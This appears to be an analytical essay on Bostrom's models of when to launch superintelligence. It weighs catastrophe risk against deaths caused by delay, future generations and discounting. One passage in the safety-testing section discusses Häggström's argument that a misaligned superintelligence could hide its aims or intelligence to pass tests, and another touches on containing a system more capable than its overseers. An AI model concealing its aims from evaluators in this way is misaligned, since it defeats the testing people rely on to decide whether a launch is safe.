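| Life expectancy after launch | Cutoff if life is equally good | Cutoff if life is twice as good | Cutoff if life is ten times as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years | 97.1% | 98.6% | 99.7% |
| 60 years | 33.3% | 66.7% | 93.3% |

These cutoffs show only how high the risk can be before launching lowers life expectancy. Bostrom made this point about the 97% figure when readers on LessWrong took the cutoffs as recommendations, and he added that calling such a risk acceptable would be misleading. The calculation ignores how the gains and losses are distributed, and it values the thousandth extra year as much as the first, which most people don't. If AI would raise the average remaining lifespan from 40 years to 80, the cutoff would be 50%, yet Bostrom thinks few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying at once.

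One reader pointed to a footnote where Bostrom treats the risk as the expected share of humanity that a launch kills. On that reading, a launch certain to kill 97% of people and give everyone else 1,400 years would score the same as one with a 97% chance of killing everyone. The reader thought almost everyone would find the first launch horrible, and argued that the second is even worse because nobody would be left to rebuild. Bostrom replied that killing people by lottery may be morally different from letting technology advance, even if the expected results are the same, and that the lottery would treat survivors and victims very unequally. Both points are reasonable, but neither is in the formula, so a policy based on the cutoff alone would leave them out.

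### The timing model

To find the best launch date, Bostrom assumes a constant hazard of *m*₀ = 1/40 a year until the launch and *m*₁ = 1/1,400 after it. The catastrophe risk starts at *p*₀ and shrinks by a fixed fraction *g* every year, so a launch after *t* years carries a risk of

*p* = *p*₀ × e^(−*rt*), where *r* = −ln(1 − *g*)

If safety work removes 20% of the remaining risk each year, *r* is 0.223. The average person's expected years of life are then

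*E*(*t*) = (1 − e^(−*m*₀*t*))/*m*₀ + e^(−*m*₀*t*) × (1 − *p*)/*m*₁

The first term is the time people live before the launch. The second is the share of people still alive at the launch, multiplied by the chance that it succeeds and by the 1,400 years they can expect to live if it does.

Waiting slightly longer changes this total in three ways. People live through the wait itself, which adds one year of life per year of waiting. The catastrophe risk falls at a rate of *rp* a year, and each percentage point of that is worth a hundredth of 1,400 years. Against these gains, a fraction *m*₀ of people die each year who would have had a 1 − *p* chance of living another 1,400 years. Dividing all three by 1,400 gives the rule for when to keep waiting:

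*rp* > *m*₀(1 − *p*) − *m*₁

Waiting is worthwhile as long as the risk falls each year by more than a break-even amount. That amount is the yearly chance of dying multiplied by the chance that a launch would have succeeded, minus 0.07 percentage points. Without the subtraction, this is the simple break-even rule, corrected for people whom the launch would have killed anyway. The subtraction accounts for the year of life people still get while waiting, which is small compared with 1,400 years.

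The two sides are equal when the risk has fallen to (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*). The time it takes to get there is

*t*\* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

If this is zero or negative, the risk is already low enough and the best choice is to launch immediately.

Suppose the risk is 20% today and safety work removes 20% of the remaining risk each year. The table shows how the two sides of the rule change over time.

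| Years waited | Catastrophe risk | Fall in risk, points per year | Fall needed to justify waiting, points per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0% | 4.5 | 1.9 |
| 1 | 16.0% | 3.6 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 12.8% | 2.9 | 2.1 |
| 3 | 10.2% | 2.3 | 2.2 |
| 3.2 | 9.8% | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| 4 | 8.2% | 1.8 | 2.2 |

The best wait is about 3.2 years, when the risk at launch is about 9.8%. Most of the change comes from the third column. The fourth column rises slowly because people who die before the launch miss out on more when the launch is safer.

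If research goes as expected, the remaining wait gets shorter each time planners repeat the calculation. After one year the risk is 16%, and the remaining wait is 2.2 years. But if the research achieves nothing and planners keep forecasting 20% progress, they will get 3.2 years every time. A LessWrong reader worried that the wait would never get shorter, so a society following this model would never launch.

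Launch dates near the one the formula gives do almost as well. In this example, launching immediately gives an average of 1,120 years of life, and waiting 3.2 years gives 1,169, a gain of about 4%. Any wait between one and six years comes within 2% of the best result, while a wait of nearly eight years is no better than launching at once. A reader who rebuilt Bostrom's model calculated how long people would wait if they were willing to give up a tenth of their life expectancy for future generations. With a 20% risk and 10% yearly progress, the wait rose from eight months to 11 years.

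Some readers objected that the 1,400-year figure is arbitrary, and one thought that a figure of a million years would have made immediate launch the best choice in all but extreme cases. Bostrom agreed that he had picked the figure somewhat arbitrarily, but raising it barely changes the timing model's result. If successful AI gave people unlimited lifespans, the best wait in the example would fall only from 3.2 to 3.1 years, because a longer life makes it more important both to survive until the launch and to survive the launch itself. Making life after the launch enormously better has the same small effect. A much lower figure changes the result more. If AI raised life expectancy only to 60 years, the best wait would be eight years.

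### Binder's earlier model

Binder's 2021 model, which Bostrom cites among earlier work, applies the same trade-off to humanity as a whole. Each year, a pandemic, a nuclear war or another danger could end human civilisation, and a successful superintelligence would remove these dangers. Launching superintelligence is also risky, but it becomes safer with time. Humanity's chance of a good future is the chance that it survives until the launch multiplied by the chance that the launch succeeds.

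If the background risk is λ and the launch risk *p* shrinks at rate *r*, waiting improves the chance of surviving both the wait and the launch as long as *rp* > λ(1 − *p*). This is Bostrom's rule with λ in place of *m*₀ and without the small deduction for the year lived while waiting. The best time to launch is when the launch risk has fallen to λ/(λ + *r*).

Binder's example uses a background extinction risk of 0.1% a year and a launch risk that falls by 10% a year. It is then best to wait until the launch risk is about 1%. With the same rate of progress but Bostrom's hazard of 2.5% a year, it is best to launch when the risk reaches 19%. If the launch risk starts at 20%, the best wait is 29 years with Binder's hazard and eight months with Bostrom's. Nearly all of that difference arises because Binder's hazard is humanity's chance of dying out in a given year, while Bostrom's is a person's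 chance of dying, which is much higher. Someone trying to save living people should therefore accept a riskier launch than someone trying to preserve the species.

Binder concluded from this that a government that fears destruction in a war may rationally launch earlier than is best for humanity, because it faces a higher background risk than humanity as a whole. If it puts its own yearly background risk at 1%, it would launch once the AI risk fell to about 9%, while humanity would do best to wait until it fell to about 1%. Suppose the AI risk is 12% and safety researchers publish a technique that lowers it to 8%. The government would then launch instead of waiting, and humanity may end up in more danger than if the researchers had not published the technique.

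The model also implies that humanity should launch eventually, however dangerous AI is, if the yearly background risk never falls below some fixed level above zero. Such a risk makes extinction certain in the end, so even a small chance of success is better than waiting forever. The argument is weaker for a launch this century, because at a background risk of 0.1% a year humanity has a 90% chance of surviving the next 100 years.

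### Why both fast and slow progress favour an early launch

In Bostrom's model, the longest waits come when safety research is going moderately well. Waits are shorter when it is going very well, and also when it is going badly, even though more work is left to do.

With a starting risk of 50%, if research removes 1% of the remaining risk a year, the first year lowers the risk by only half a point. The rule requires a fall of about 1.2 points to justify waiting, so it is best to launch immediately. If research removes 99% a year, the risk falls to 0.5% after one year, and there is little left to reduce by waiting longer. The best waiting time is longest, at 9.6 years, when research removes about 8% a year. At that rate, the risk falls fast enough to justify each year's deaths from delay, but slowly enough that a lot of risk remains to be reduced the next year.

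In the basic model, the starting risk affects how long people should wait but not the risk at which they should launch, which depends on the hazards and the rate of progress. With progress of 10% a year, people should launch once the risk is down to 19%, whether it started at 20% or 80%. With progress of 50% a year, they should wait until it is about 3%. So the harder the safety problem is, the more danger people should accept under the model. That makes sense for someone who wants to maximise present people's life expectancy, since those people will die if the wait is too long. But it is close to the opposite of how regulators usually treat a dangerous product whose makers can't work out how to fix it.

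In *full speed ahead*, Häggström treats the paper as a case for rushing and points out that it sometimes favours an immediate launch even at a 95% risk. He is right, but in the basic timing table this result appears only in the row where safety research makes no progress, so waiting can't help and the choice is again between launching now and never launching. If research removes even 0.1% of the risk a year, the best wait at a 95% starting risk is 17 years. But that wait lowers the risk only to about 93%, so Häggström could fairly reply that the conclusion is almost as alarming.

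### The death rate in the model

The calculations above use an annual risk of death that is too high for a short delay. Bostrom gets his average of 40 remaining years by subtracting the world's median age, a little over 30, from life expectancy at birth, about 73. That is a reasonable rough average, but the constant 2.5% annual risk he derives from it is about three times the actual death rate.

If the worked example uses the crude death rate of 0.77% instead of 2.5%, the risk at which waiting stops being worthwhile falls from 9.8% to 3.0%, and the best wait lengthens from 3.2 years to about 8.5 years.

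A constant 0.77% would be wrong in the long run too, because it implies that people have 130 years left without AI. But the timing formula uses the hazard only for the period before the launch, so the figure needs to be accurate only for the next few years or decades. The earlier projections of deaths among people alive today imply an average hazard of about 0.8% a year over the next ten years, 1.0% over the ten after that, and 2.2% in the fifth decade. Even 50 years from now, the hazard would still be below the figure Bostrom applies from the first day. Using 0.83% for the first decade gives a best wait of 8.1 years in the example, so a constant 0.77% is close enough.

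The table compares the two hazards for several starting risks and rates of progress. The first figure in each cell uses Bostrom's 2.5% and the second uses 0.77%.

| Share of remaining risk removed each year | Best wait at 5% starting risk | Best wait at 20% starting risk | Best wait at 50% starting risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | None / none | 0.7 / 11.1 years | 9.4 / 19.8 years |
| 20% | None / 2.3 years | 3.2 / 8.5 years | 7.3 / 12.6 years |
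| 50% | 0.6 / 2.3 years | 2.6 / 4.3 years | 3.9 / 5.6 years |
| 90% | 0.7 / 1.2 years | 1.3 / 1.8 years | 1.7 / 2.2 years |

The correction matters most when progress is slow. With a 20% risk, it lengthens the wait from eight months to 11 years at 10% progress, but adds about half a year at 90% progress. The longest waits in the table are slightly too long because the hazard rises as today's people age. Allowing for that reduces the 19.8-year wait to about 17 years.

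The assumed death rate can also determine whether people should wait at all. Suppose the risk is 10%, the lower figure Nanda has given, and research halves it every five years, as Barnett's critic guessed. Launching immediately is then best under the death rate Bostrom uses, but waiting a little over five years is best under the actual death rate. At Barnett's 4% risk, launching immediately is best under either rate.

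Readers on LessWrong criticised the paper's moral framework, its figure of 1,400 years and its brief treatment of other ways to extend life, but none of them seems to have questioned the 2.5% figure. The reader who rebuilt the model found a misprint. For a 95% risk and 1% yearly progress, Bostrom's table gives a wait of 14.3 years, but his formula gives 31.4.

His more elaborate versions reduce the effect of the correction without removing it. If each future year counts for 3% less than the one before, and life after the launch is twice as good as life now, the best wait in the worked example is 1.5 years with his hazard and 3.8 years with the actual death rate. If AI would prevent only some of today's deaths, the best wait is longer still.

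### Pausing once the system exists

Bostrom expects safety research to progress rapidly just after AGI becomes available, then slow down as researchers run out of easier problems. Before AGI exists, researchers can study only weaker systems and guess which of their methods will still work on AGI. Once it exists, they can test the real system under controlled conditions and use its abilities to speed up their work.

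He divides the time after AGI arrives into four phases. In the main version, research reduces risk at a rate of 70% a year for the first 3.6 months, 25% a year for the next year, 5% a year for the following five years and 2% a year after that. The risk falls by 30% in the first phase. By the end of the second, 1.3 years after AGI arrives, it has fallen by nearly half in total, so an initial risk of 50% would be down to about 26%.

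The table shows the best pause lengths if AGI is available today, with his usual settings for discounting, quality of life and mild risk aversion. Each column after the first uses a different hazard during the pause.

| Catastrophe risk when AGI arrives | Best pause, hazard 1 in 40 | Best pause, hazard 1 in 1,400 | Best pause, hazard 1 in 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.6 months | 4.9 months | 2.9 months |
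| 20% | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 6.6 months |
| 50% | 1.3 years | 6.3 years | 1.3 years |
| 80% | 6.3 years | 18 years | 2.6 years |

The last two columns show Bostrom's cases of a medical breakthrough before the launch and of a more dangerous world. The actual death rate of 0.77% lies between the rates of one in 40 and one in 1,400 used in the second and third columns, so those columns give a range for the corrected pause. At a 50% risk, for example, the best pause with the actual death rate would be between 1.3 and 6.3 years. At 20%, the correction makes no difference because the pause is 1.3 years in both columns.

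Many of the answers are exactly 3.6 months, 1.3 years or 6.3 years, the points at which one phase ends and a slower one begins. Waiting is worthwhile while progress is fast and often stops being worthwhile as soon as it slows. The lengths of the best pauses therefore depend largely on the phase lengths Bostrom assumed, and he has no data on how long a burst of safety progress would last. He advises readers not to dwell on the specific numbers. The model better supports his general point that a pause does the most good when safety research is going fastest, which he expects to be soon after AGI arrives.

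If AGI is still some years away, research in the meantime lowers the risk and shortens the best pause. With 20 years of 5% progress beforehand, the best pause for a risk that would be 50% today is 11 months, compared with 1.3 years if AGI is available now.

Bostrom then considers the case where people can also choose how quickly to reach AGI. Suppose it would normally arrive in five years, research removes 5% of the risk a year until then, and the risk today is 50%. The best plan in his model is to build AGI immediately and pause for 1.3 years before launching it, which is still 3.7 years before it would otherwise have arrived. If the risk today is 80%, it is better not to speed up development, and to pause for 2.2 years after AGI arrives. He sums up the general approach as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

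The case for hurrying depends heavily on the death rate. In the 50% example, an extra year of research before AGI arrives would lower the eventual launch risk of 26% by about 1.3 percentage points. Without discounting, the rule requires a fall of 1.8 points at Bostrom's hazard and 0.5 points at the actual death rate, so the extra year is worthwhile only at the actual rate. The model also assumes that the burst of progress would be just as large after a rushed start, although researchers who had spent five years preparing might learn more from the finished system than those who hadn't prepared.

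Bostrom's model also assumes that AI can cause a catastrophe only when someone launches it, so a finished system does no harm while researchers study it. This assumption favours long pauses after AGI arrives. Gan's model includes a risk from keeping the system running, so a late pause with ordinary safety research can do more harm than good. Which model fits better depends on how well a company can contain a system more capable than its own staff. If containment is unreliable, the best time to pause is earlier, before the most dangerous system exists.

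### Letting safety tests decide

In Bostrom's last model, the decision-maker no longer knows the risk exactly. They know only that it was 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99% when AGI arrived, with each value equally likely. They test the system each time research has cut the risk by another fifth. The probability that it fails equals its current risk, so a system with a 16% risk passes 84% of the time.

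The first test comes about two months after AGI arrives, when the average risk has fallen from 50% to 40%. A pass lowers the estimate to about 24%, and a failure raises it to about 64%. One test is therefore quite informative about whether the system is terrible, but it can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one, and a single pass is much weaker evidence than several in a row.

When the system can be tested, the best plan is to launch soon if it keeps passing and wait longer if it keeps failing. With the phases described above, the decision-maker waits an average of 1.4 years if the system's true risk is 1% and 8.9 years if it is 99%. A decision-maker who knew from the beginning that the risk was 1% would launch immediately, so in that case not knowing causes more than a year of unnecessary delay.

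Testing can make the average wait longer or shorter. Bostrom compares a decision-maker who runs tests with one who starts out equally uncertain but runs none. With the phases above, testing lengthens the average wait from 3.9 to 5.1 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. If research in the third phase removes 10% of the risk a year instead of 5%, testing shortens the wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years and raises the risk at launch from 15.4% to 16.9%. That higher risk is worth accepting because more people live to see the launch. Testing improves welfare by about 3 to 4% in both cases, and by less in the other scenarios. Bostrom attributes the small gains partly to the tests being few and crude, and notes that real tests could also guide research.

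These results assume that a dangerous system can't hide its danger. Häggström, criticising a claim by Amodei in *full speed ahead*, argues that a misaligned superintelligence may understand its situation well enough to conceal its aims or its intelligence, and that today's systems already show early signs of such awareness. If every system, however dangerous, could pass the first test, passing would provide no information and the average risk would still be 40%. A decision-maker who trusted the test would believe the risk was 24% and might launch years too early. Bostrom adds that testing is useful only if the people in charge are willing to act on a failure, which may be hard for a company whose competitors are a few months behind.

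## Deciding which people count and how far ahead to look

Bostrom's timing model maximises the life expectancy of people alive today, so it gives no weight to anyone born later. Counting future people changes the result more than any input discussed so far, because a catastrophe would prevent all of them from living, while a delay would mostly make them wait for the technology.

### Adding future lives to the break-even rule

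Suppose *N* people are alive, a fraction *m* of them die each year, and *F* more people will live in the future if humanity survives. A year of delay leads to *mN* deaths, and a catastrophe costs *N* + *F* lives. The break-even rate is therefore

*m* × *N*/(*N* + *F*)

If *F* is zero, this reduces to the simple rule, with its threshold of 0.77 percentage points. *F* can be a weighted count. Someone who thinks a future life matters a tenth as much as a present one can enter a tenth of the number of future lives.

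The table converts *F* into years of births at today's rate of about 133 million a year. Its last row uses 10²³, a figure from Bostrom's early work on space settlement.

| Future lives counted | Break-even rate, counting deaths during the delay | Break-even rate with a 0.1% yearly risk of extinction from other causes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.77 points | 0.87 points |
| As many as are alive now (about 60 years of births) | 0.39 points | 0.49 points |
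| Ten times as many (about 600 years) | 0.07 points | 0.17 points |
| 16,000 times as many (about a million years) | 0.00005 points | 0.10 points |
| 10²³ | 0.00000000000006 points | 0.10 points |

The values in the middle column span 13 orders of magnitude, while those in the last column span less than one. In the last column, each year of waiting carries a 0.1% chance that a pandemic, a war or something else ends humanity, as in Binder's example, and a successful launch would remove that danger. A year's delay therefore loses an expected 0.1% of all future lives, however many there are. This keeps the break-even rate from falling much below 0.1 points, though it falls slightly further if the launch itself is likely to fail. Nobody knows the actual background risk. At 0.01% a year, the floor would be ten times lower, so for someone who counts a very large number of future lives, the estimate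 of background risk matters much more than the number of people who die during the delay.

The formula also assumes that deaths during the delay leave the number of future people unchanged. If each person who died would otherwise have had a proportional share of all future descendants, the delay would also prevent *mF* future lives, and the break-even rate would return to *m*, or 0.77 points. *Is Extinction Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?* (Alexandrie and Eden, 2025) argues that reducing extinction risk is not uniquely cost-effective in standard population models. For a delay to AI, though, the link between present deaths and future population is probably weak. Most people who die in a given year are past having children, and the size of a distant population probably depends more on resources than on how many ancestors it had.

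### Why a point of risk can outweigh ten million years

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) makes the best-known argument for patience, but it begins with a case for haste. It estimates how many people could live in the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own. The supercluster has about 10¹³ stars, and if each supported 10¹⁰ people, 10²³ could be alive at once. With lives of about a century, every second of delay in settling the region would lose more than 10¹³ potential lives. If computers could run human minds, the loss would be about 10²⁹ lives a second. These estimates seem to imply that a utilitarian should speed up technology as much as possible.

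Bostrom rejects that conclusion because the settlement might never happen. Galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay that people could realistically cause or prevent would last years or decades. If the settled future lasts a billion years, a one-year delay loses a billionth of its value. Raising the chance of reaching it by one percentage point gains a hundredth of its value, as much as a 10-million-year delay would lose. His own figure is "over 10 million years", and he concludes that a utilitarian should put reducing existential risk ahead of everything else.

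As a break-even rate, this is 0.0000001 percentage points per year of delay. That is far above the last entry in the middle column because, in this calculation, future people also lose from the delay. Each year of delay loses around 10²¹ future lives, so the 63 million present-day deaths hardly affect the total.

Later writers often use "astronomical waste" to mean the loss from extinction. Bostrom used it to mean the loss from delay, which he thought mattered much less than extinction (see the Effective Altruism Forum page *Astronomical waste*).

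The 10-million-year figure measures relative importance, and actually waiting that long would make no sense. If the background extinction risk were 0.1% a year, humanity would have about a one in 22,000 chance of surviving even a 10,000-year wait. The argument still supports accepting a delay of years or decades for a very small reduction in risk, as long as waiting isn't itself dangerous.

### Whether a delay costs the future anything

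The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Shaping humanity’s longterm trajectory*, works out more generally what the long-term future gains from faster progress. He imagines a graph of how much value humanity produces at each moment, with the total value of the future as the area under the curve. Bringing all progress forward by a year shifts the curve to the left. Humanity skips a year at today's level and, if its end comes on a fixed date, gains a year at the final level. The net gain is

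(value per year at the end − value per year now) × 1 year

The value of a one-year advance doesn't depend on how long the future lasts, but a reduction in existential risk is worth more the longer the future is, because it raises the expected value of all of it. If humanity has a million good years ahead, a one-year advance is worth about as much as a one-in-a-million improvement in the chance of survival, which Ord thinks is much easier to achieve. A one-year delay loses what a one-year advance would gain, so on these assumptions it breaks even if it lowers the risk by roughly 0.0001 percentage points.

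The result changes if humanity's end depends on its own progress. A supervolcano or the death of the sun would come on the same date whatever people invented. But if people will eventually invent something that destroys them, advancing progress by a year also brings the end forward by a year. Humanity then loses a year at today's level and gains nothing at the end, so delaying all progress by a year would be slightly good for the future, even if it made nothing safer. Ord's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (Forethought, 2024) compares advancing progress in this case to skipping a good early track on an album that keeps improving, since the listener reaches the best songs sooner but hears one song fewer.

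Ord doesn't claim to know which kind of ending is more likely, and says he isn't arguing against progress. His calculation also shifts all kinds of progress earlier or later together. Delaying AI while safety research, medicine and government keep improving changes the order in which advances arrive, which he treats as a separate kind of intervention with potentially much larger effects. His framework therefore gives a reason to doubt that a delay does much harm to the far future, but whether a particular delay helps depends on how much risk it removes.

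### People alive now and people born before the launch

*Astronomical Waste* also considers someone who cares only about people who exist or will come to exist. Bostrom writes that if none of the roughly six billion people then alive would live long enough to benefit from settling space, extinction would take an average of 40 years of life from each of them. He calls that a large disaster, but similar in scale to poverty, hunger and disease, so preventing it wouldn't automatically come first.

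Bostrom then argues that nobody should put the chance of some present people living that long below about 1%, because technology forecasts have been so poor. If the benefits to them would be enormous, even this small chance matters a great deal. On the person-affecting view, humanity must survive and people alive today must live to see the benefits. Faster progress makes it more likely that they will, so the risk of dying of old age has to be weighed against the risk of a catastrophe. His 2026 paper quantifies this trade-off. He has said that the matching analysis for future generations "might never get done".

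It is less clear who belongs in the group that "will come to exist". Bostrom points out in a footnote that almost any large decision changes which people are born. If a government delays AI, couples meet at different times and different sperm fertilise different eggs. A girl born in 2034 after the delay is a different person from any girl born that year without it, so neither is better or worse off than she would have been. In practice, this leaves only people already alive, and perhaps those already conceived.

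But a launch that goes wrong in 2036 would also kill about 1.3 billion children born between now and then. Counting only people alive today leaves these children out, which is hard to defend to the people who will make the launch decision, because by then the children will be alive too.

Including people born before the launch makes little difference if the launch is near. In ten years, about 7.7 billion of the people alive today will still be living, and about 70 million of them will die each year, which gives a break-even rate of 0.91 percentage points. Counting everyone alive by then gives about 74 million deaths among 9 billion people, or 0.82 points. The gap is much wider for a launch 50 years away, when the yearly death rate will be about 2.2% among the survivors of today's population but probably nearer 1% for the whole population. Anyone making a person-affecting calculation for a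 distant launch should therefore state whether it covers the people alive at the time of the calculation or those alive at the launch.

Some readers reject the restriction altogether. In *full speed ahead*, Häggström says he cares about future generations and objects that Bostrom's analysis leaves them out. A reader on LessWrong argued that the same reasoning would have told every earlier generation to gamble everything on a slim chance of immortality. When another reader said that society obviously shouldn't make decisions on a person-affecting basis, Bostrom replied that voters and governments usually use a far narrower one. He is largely right about politics, but governments' neglect of people in other countries or later centuries isn't evidence that those people don't matter.

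### Barnett's reasons for setting the far future aside

In his 2025 post, Barnett argued that Bostrom's reasoning about extinction doesn't apply to AI. An asteroid that wiped out complex life would leave nobody to settle the galaxy, but AI systems that killed humanity could build their own civilisation. Barnett (2026) calls this a "catastrophe of replacement" in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*. It would be terrible for the eight billion people alive, but the future after it might still be valuable. He concludes that the decision should rest on how AI could harm or help people alive today.

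To put this argument into the formula, let *s* be the share of the future's value that would survive if AI systems replaced humans. A catastrophe then costs *N* + (1 − *s*)*F*, and the break-even rate becomes

*m* × *N*/(*N* + (1 − *s*)*F*)

The table uses a future of a million years at today's birth rate.

| Share of the future's value that AI successors would preserve | Break-even rate |
|---|---|
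| 0% | 0.00005 points |
| 90% | 0.0005 points |
| 99% | 0.005 points |
| 99.9% | 0.05 points |
| 99.99% | 0.3 points |
| 100% | 0.77 points |

The future would thus stop affecting the comparison only if AI successors preserved nearly all of its value. Suppose someone is 90% sure that AI minds would have experiences worth as much as ours, and thinks they would otherwise have no experiences at all. That person's expected *s* is 90%, and the break-even rate is still more than a thousand times lower than the simple rule's.

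Barnett replies that an AI civilisation might also be much better than a human one, and he sees no reason except bias towards our own species to assume it would be worse. He also thinks it is confused to suppose that only biological brains can produce moral value. If the good and bad possibilities balanced exactly, *s* would average 100% and his conclusion would follow. But suspending judgement about whether an AI civilisation would be better or worse doesn't establish that the average is exactly 100%.

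Commenters on the 2025 post gave reasons to expect *s* to be lower. One said that he valued human civilisation continuing over an AI civilisation that had killed everyone. Another argued that AI systems probably wouldn't care about the things humans care about, and that humans are the only guide to what those things are. Barnett asked whose values this meant, since people disagree, and suggested replacing "human values" with "North American values" to see how arbitrary the argument sounds. His test works against the preference for our own species, but less well against the worry that AI systems might fill the galaxy with something hardly anyone would value, because a North American and a Nigerian agree about friendship and pain far more than either might agree with an arbitrary machine.

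Barnett also objects that nobody can predict the effects of a policy over millions of years, an argument that doesn't depend on AI successors. Experts disagree about what effects housing rules will have in 20 years, and almost nobody would accept a disastrous war because someone had calculated that its benefits over the next billion years would outweigh the harm. He sees no reason to treat AI differently.

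Charlie Guthmann, replying to the post, argued that predictability depends on the question. Someone watching chimpanzees five million years ago who was told that humans were coming couldn't have predicted much in detail, but might have guessed that humans would dominate and that chimpanzees would become rarer. Extinction is also unusually easy to project forward because it is permanent, so a forecaster has to judge only whether the next few decades will end in catastrophe. Ord gives this permanence as the reason existential risks are a clear case of present actions with lasting effects.

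Guthmann pointed out that Bostrom's argument requires the lives ahead to be worth living on balance, and that people disagree about this. Someone who has no idea whether those lives would be worth living can't put a large positive number into the formula for *F*. This argument seems to be the most defensible version of Barnett's position, though it would weaken the long-term case for deflecting an asteroid just as much.

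Barnett argues that, for those who do expect a good future, a delay must also put the world on a permanently better path. He doubts that it would, since AI may end up in control whenever it arrives. A delay that only moves the same catastrophe from 2035 to 2040 gives people five more years but doesn't change the far future. Barnett's condition is reasonable, but it is already part of the calculation, because the break-even rate measures the reduction in the total chance of catastrophe.

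Barnett gives extinction risk some weight. He would accept a one-year delay that cut it by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay that cut it by one point. He says the longer delay would lead to nearly a billion deaths, although the UN projections suggest about 0.6 billion among people now alive. The first delay cuts the risk by ten points per year, which is above the simple threshold of 0.77, and the second cuts it by 0.1 points per year, which is below it.

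### The thresholds people named in 2025

The second of those trades is right at the break-even rate of one of Barnett's critics. In their 2025 exchange, the participants' figures differ by a factor of about 500, partly because they cover different things.

| Fall in risk needed for a year's delay | Who gave it | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Closer to 1 point than 0.1 | Barnett | What he takes common-sense morality to imply, judging by how people spend money and vote |
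| 0.1 points | The critic who thought a pause of up to five years could halve the risk | His overall view, including wars, pandemics and other shocks during the delay; also his guess at common-sense morality |
| 0.01 points | Another participant | The extinction risk he thinks society would accept for getting AI a year sooner |
| 0.002 points | The same critic | His own values if human deaths were the only cost of delay |

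The critic's two personal figures differ by a factor of 50 because of what might happen during a delay. He was imagining a time when at least the United States was already taking strong action on safety. He put the chance of a major outside shock at around 1% a year, and thought there was a substantial chance that such a shock would leave AI in the hands of a less careful government or company. For him, the risk of losing good conditions for a launch is a far stronger reason not to delay than the deaths are.

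His lower figure also shows how much weight he gives to the future. The formula gives 0.002 points only if *F* is about 380 times the present population, or around 3 trillion lives. That is far below 10²³, although he describes himself as mostly longtermist. He said he had given some weight to common-sense ethics, and even that partial compromise greatly reduces *F*.

He reached 0.1 points for common-sense morality without appealing to the distant future. He thinks most people care much more about children growing up than about old people living longer, and don't regard death after a long healthy life as very bad. As a rough check, he halved the yearly death rate of Americans in their thirties, about 0.25%, to allow for a preference for children. Barnett pointed to society's large spending on health care and small spending on existential risk, along with government debt, low savings and falling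 birth rates. The critic agreed that people care substantially about living longer, but doubted that spending patterns are a good guide to what they value.

The participant who proposed 0.01 points said he would be extremely surprised if any government knowingly accepted a 0.1% risk of extinction to get AGI a year early. The critic replied that governments already tolerate large nuclear risks that they could reduce. He also suspected that people would judge the same trade differently depending on whether it meant speeding AI up or holding it back. If so, changing the wording of a survey could produce either threshold.

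Several of these figures cover existential risk, not just extinction, but the critic's adjustment for people who survive a takeover is small compared with the differences in the table.

### Discounting later years

A discount rate gives less weight to benefits the later they arrive. If each year counts for 1% less than the one before, an endless stream of equal years is worth about 100 years of the present. Discounting future births therefore keeps *F* small. At today's birth rate, a 3% discount rate makes all future lives count for about as much as half the present population, which gives a break-even rate of 0.50 percentage points. The break-even rate falls to 0.30 points with a 1% discount rate and 0.05 with a 0.1% discount rate. Even a 1% discount rate largely removes the far future from the calculation.

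Ord rejects discounting people's welfare merely because it comes later. Economists have good reasons to discount money, because people can invest it and because richer people get less from each additional dollar. Neither reason applies to welfare itself. Ord also cites experiments suggesting that people, though they may be impatient about their own pleasures, are roughly indifferent to when benefits reach others. Barnett has defended a small discount rate on the practical ground that forecasts get less accurate further into the future. That justifies assigning lower probabilities to distant benefits, but the uncertainty needn't grow at a constant rate, and the effects of some events, such as extinction, don't fade.

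Discounting works differently when applied to years within the lives of people alive today. Bostrom finds that if life after the launch is longer but no better, discounting always favours waiting. Most of the 1,400 years that AI might provide are far away, so discounting removes most of their value, while the risk of dying at the launch is close. At a 3% discount rate, those 1,400 years are worth about 33 present years, compared with 18 for an ordinary remaining life.

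If life after the launch is also much better, impatience has the opposite effect, because each year of waiting postpones the improvement. The table applies his formula to the earlier example, with a 20% starting risk, safety work that removes 20% of the remaining risk each year, and his mortality hazard of 2.5%.

| Yearly discount rate | Best wait if life after launch is equally good | Best wait if it is twice as good | Best wait if it is ten times as good |
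|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.2 years | 3.1 years | 3.1 years |
| 1.5% | 3.5 years | 2.2 years | 1.4 years |
| 3% | 3.7 years | 1.5 years | 0.3 years |
| 5% | 4.0 years | 0.8 years | None |

In this example, a 3% discount rate brings the launch forward instead of delaying it if life afterwards is more than about 11% better than life now. Almost everyone who wants superintelligence expects a larger improvement, so for them discounting is usually a reason to hurry. With the actual death rate, the same discount rate shortens the wait even more, from 8.2 years to 3.8 if life becomes twice as good. Bostrom notes that under these conditions it could be best to launch eventually even if people stopped dying.

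Jones compares using AI immediately with never using it, in a model that counts future generations. He finds that giving the future more weight can lower or raise the highest extinction risk worth accepting, depending on whether AI also reduces the death rate. He gives the future much more weight by lowering the discount rate, net of the birth rate, from 1% a year to −0.45%. With a risk aversion of γ = 2 and AI that makes people infinitely rich at once, the highest acceptable risk falls from 7.1% to 3.1%, because there is more future to lose while the gain from wealth stays limited. If AI also halves the death rate, from 1% to 0.5% a year, the highest acceptable risk rises from 30.4% to 91.2%.

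The second result comes mostly from the ratio of two small rates. In the model, the value of the future is roughly one divided by the sum of the net discount rate and the death rate. Without AI that sum is 0.55%, which makes the future worth about 180 years at a constant level of welfare. With AI it is 0.05%, which makes the future worth 2,000 years. The future with AI is then 11 times as valuable, so a one in 11 chance of reaching it is enough to break even.

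Part of this comes from holding the birth rate constant, so that a lower death rate makes the population grow faster forever. Jones argues that this assumption isn't essential, and gives an example in which a fixed number of people are born each year and AI doubles their lifespans. In that example, a utilitarian who doesn't discount would still accept a risk of up to 50%. That risk is very large but far below 91%, so the assumption about population growth matters more than he suggests.

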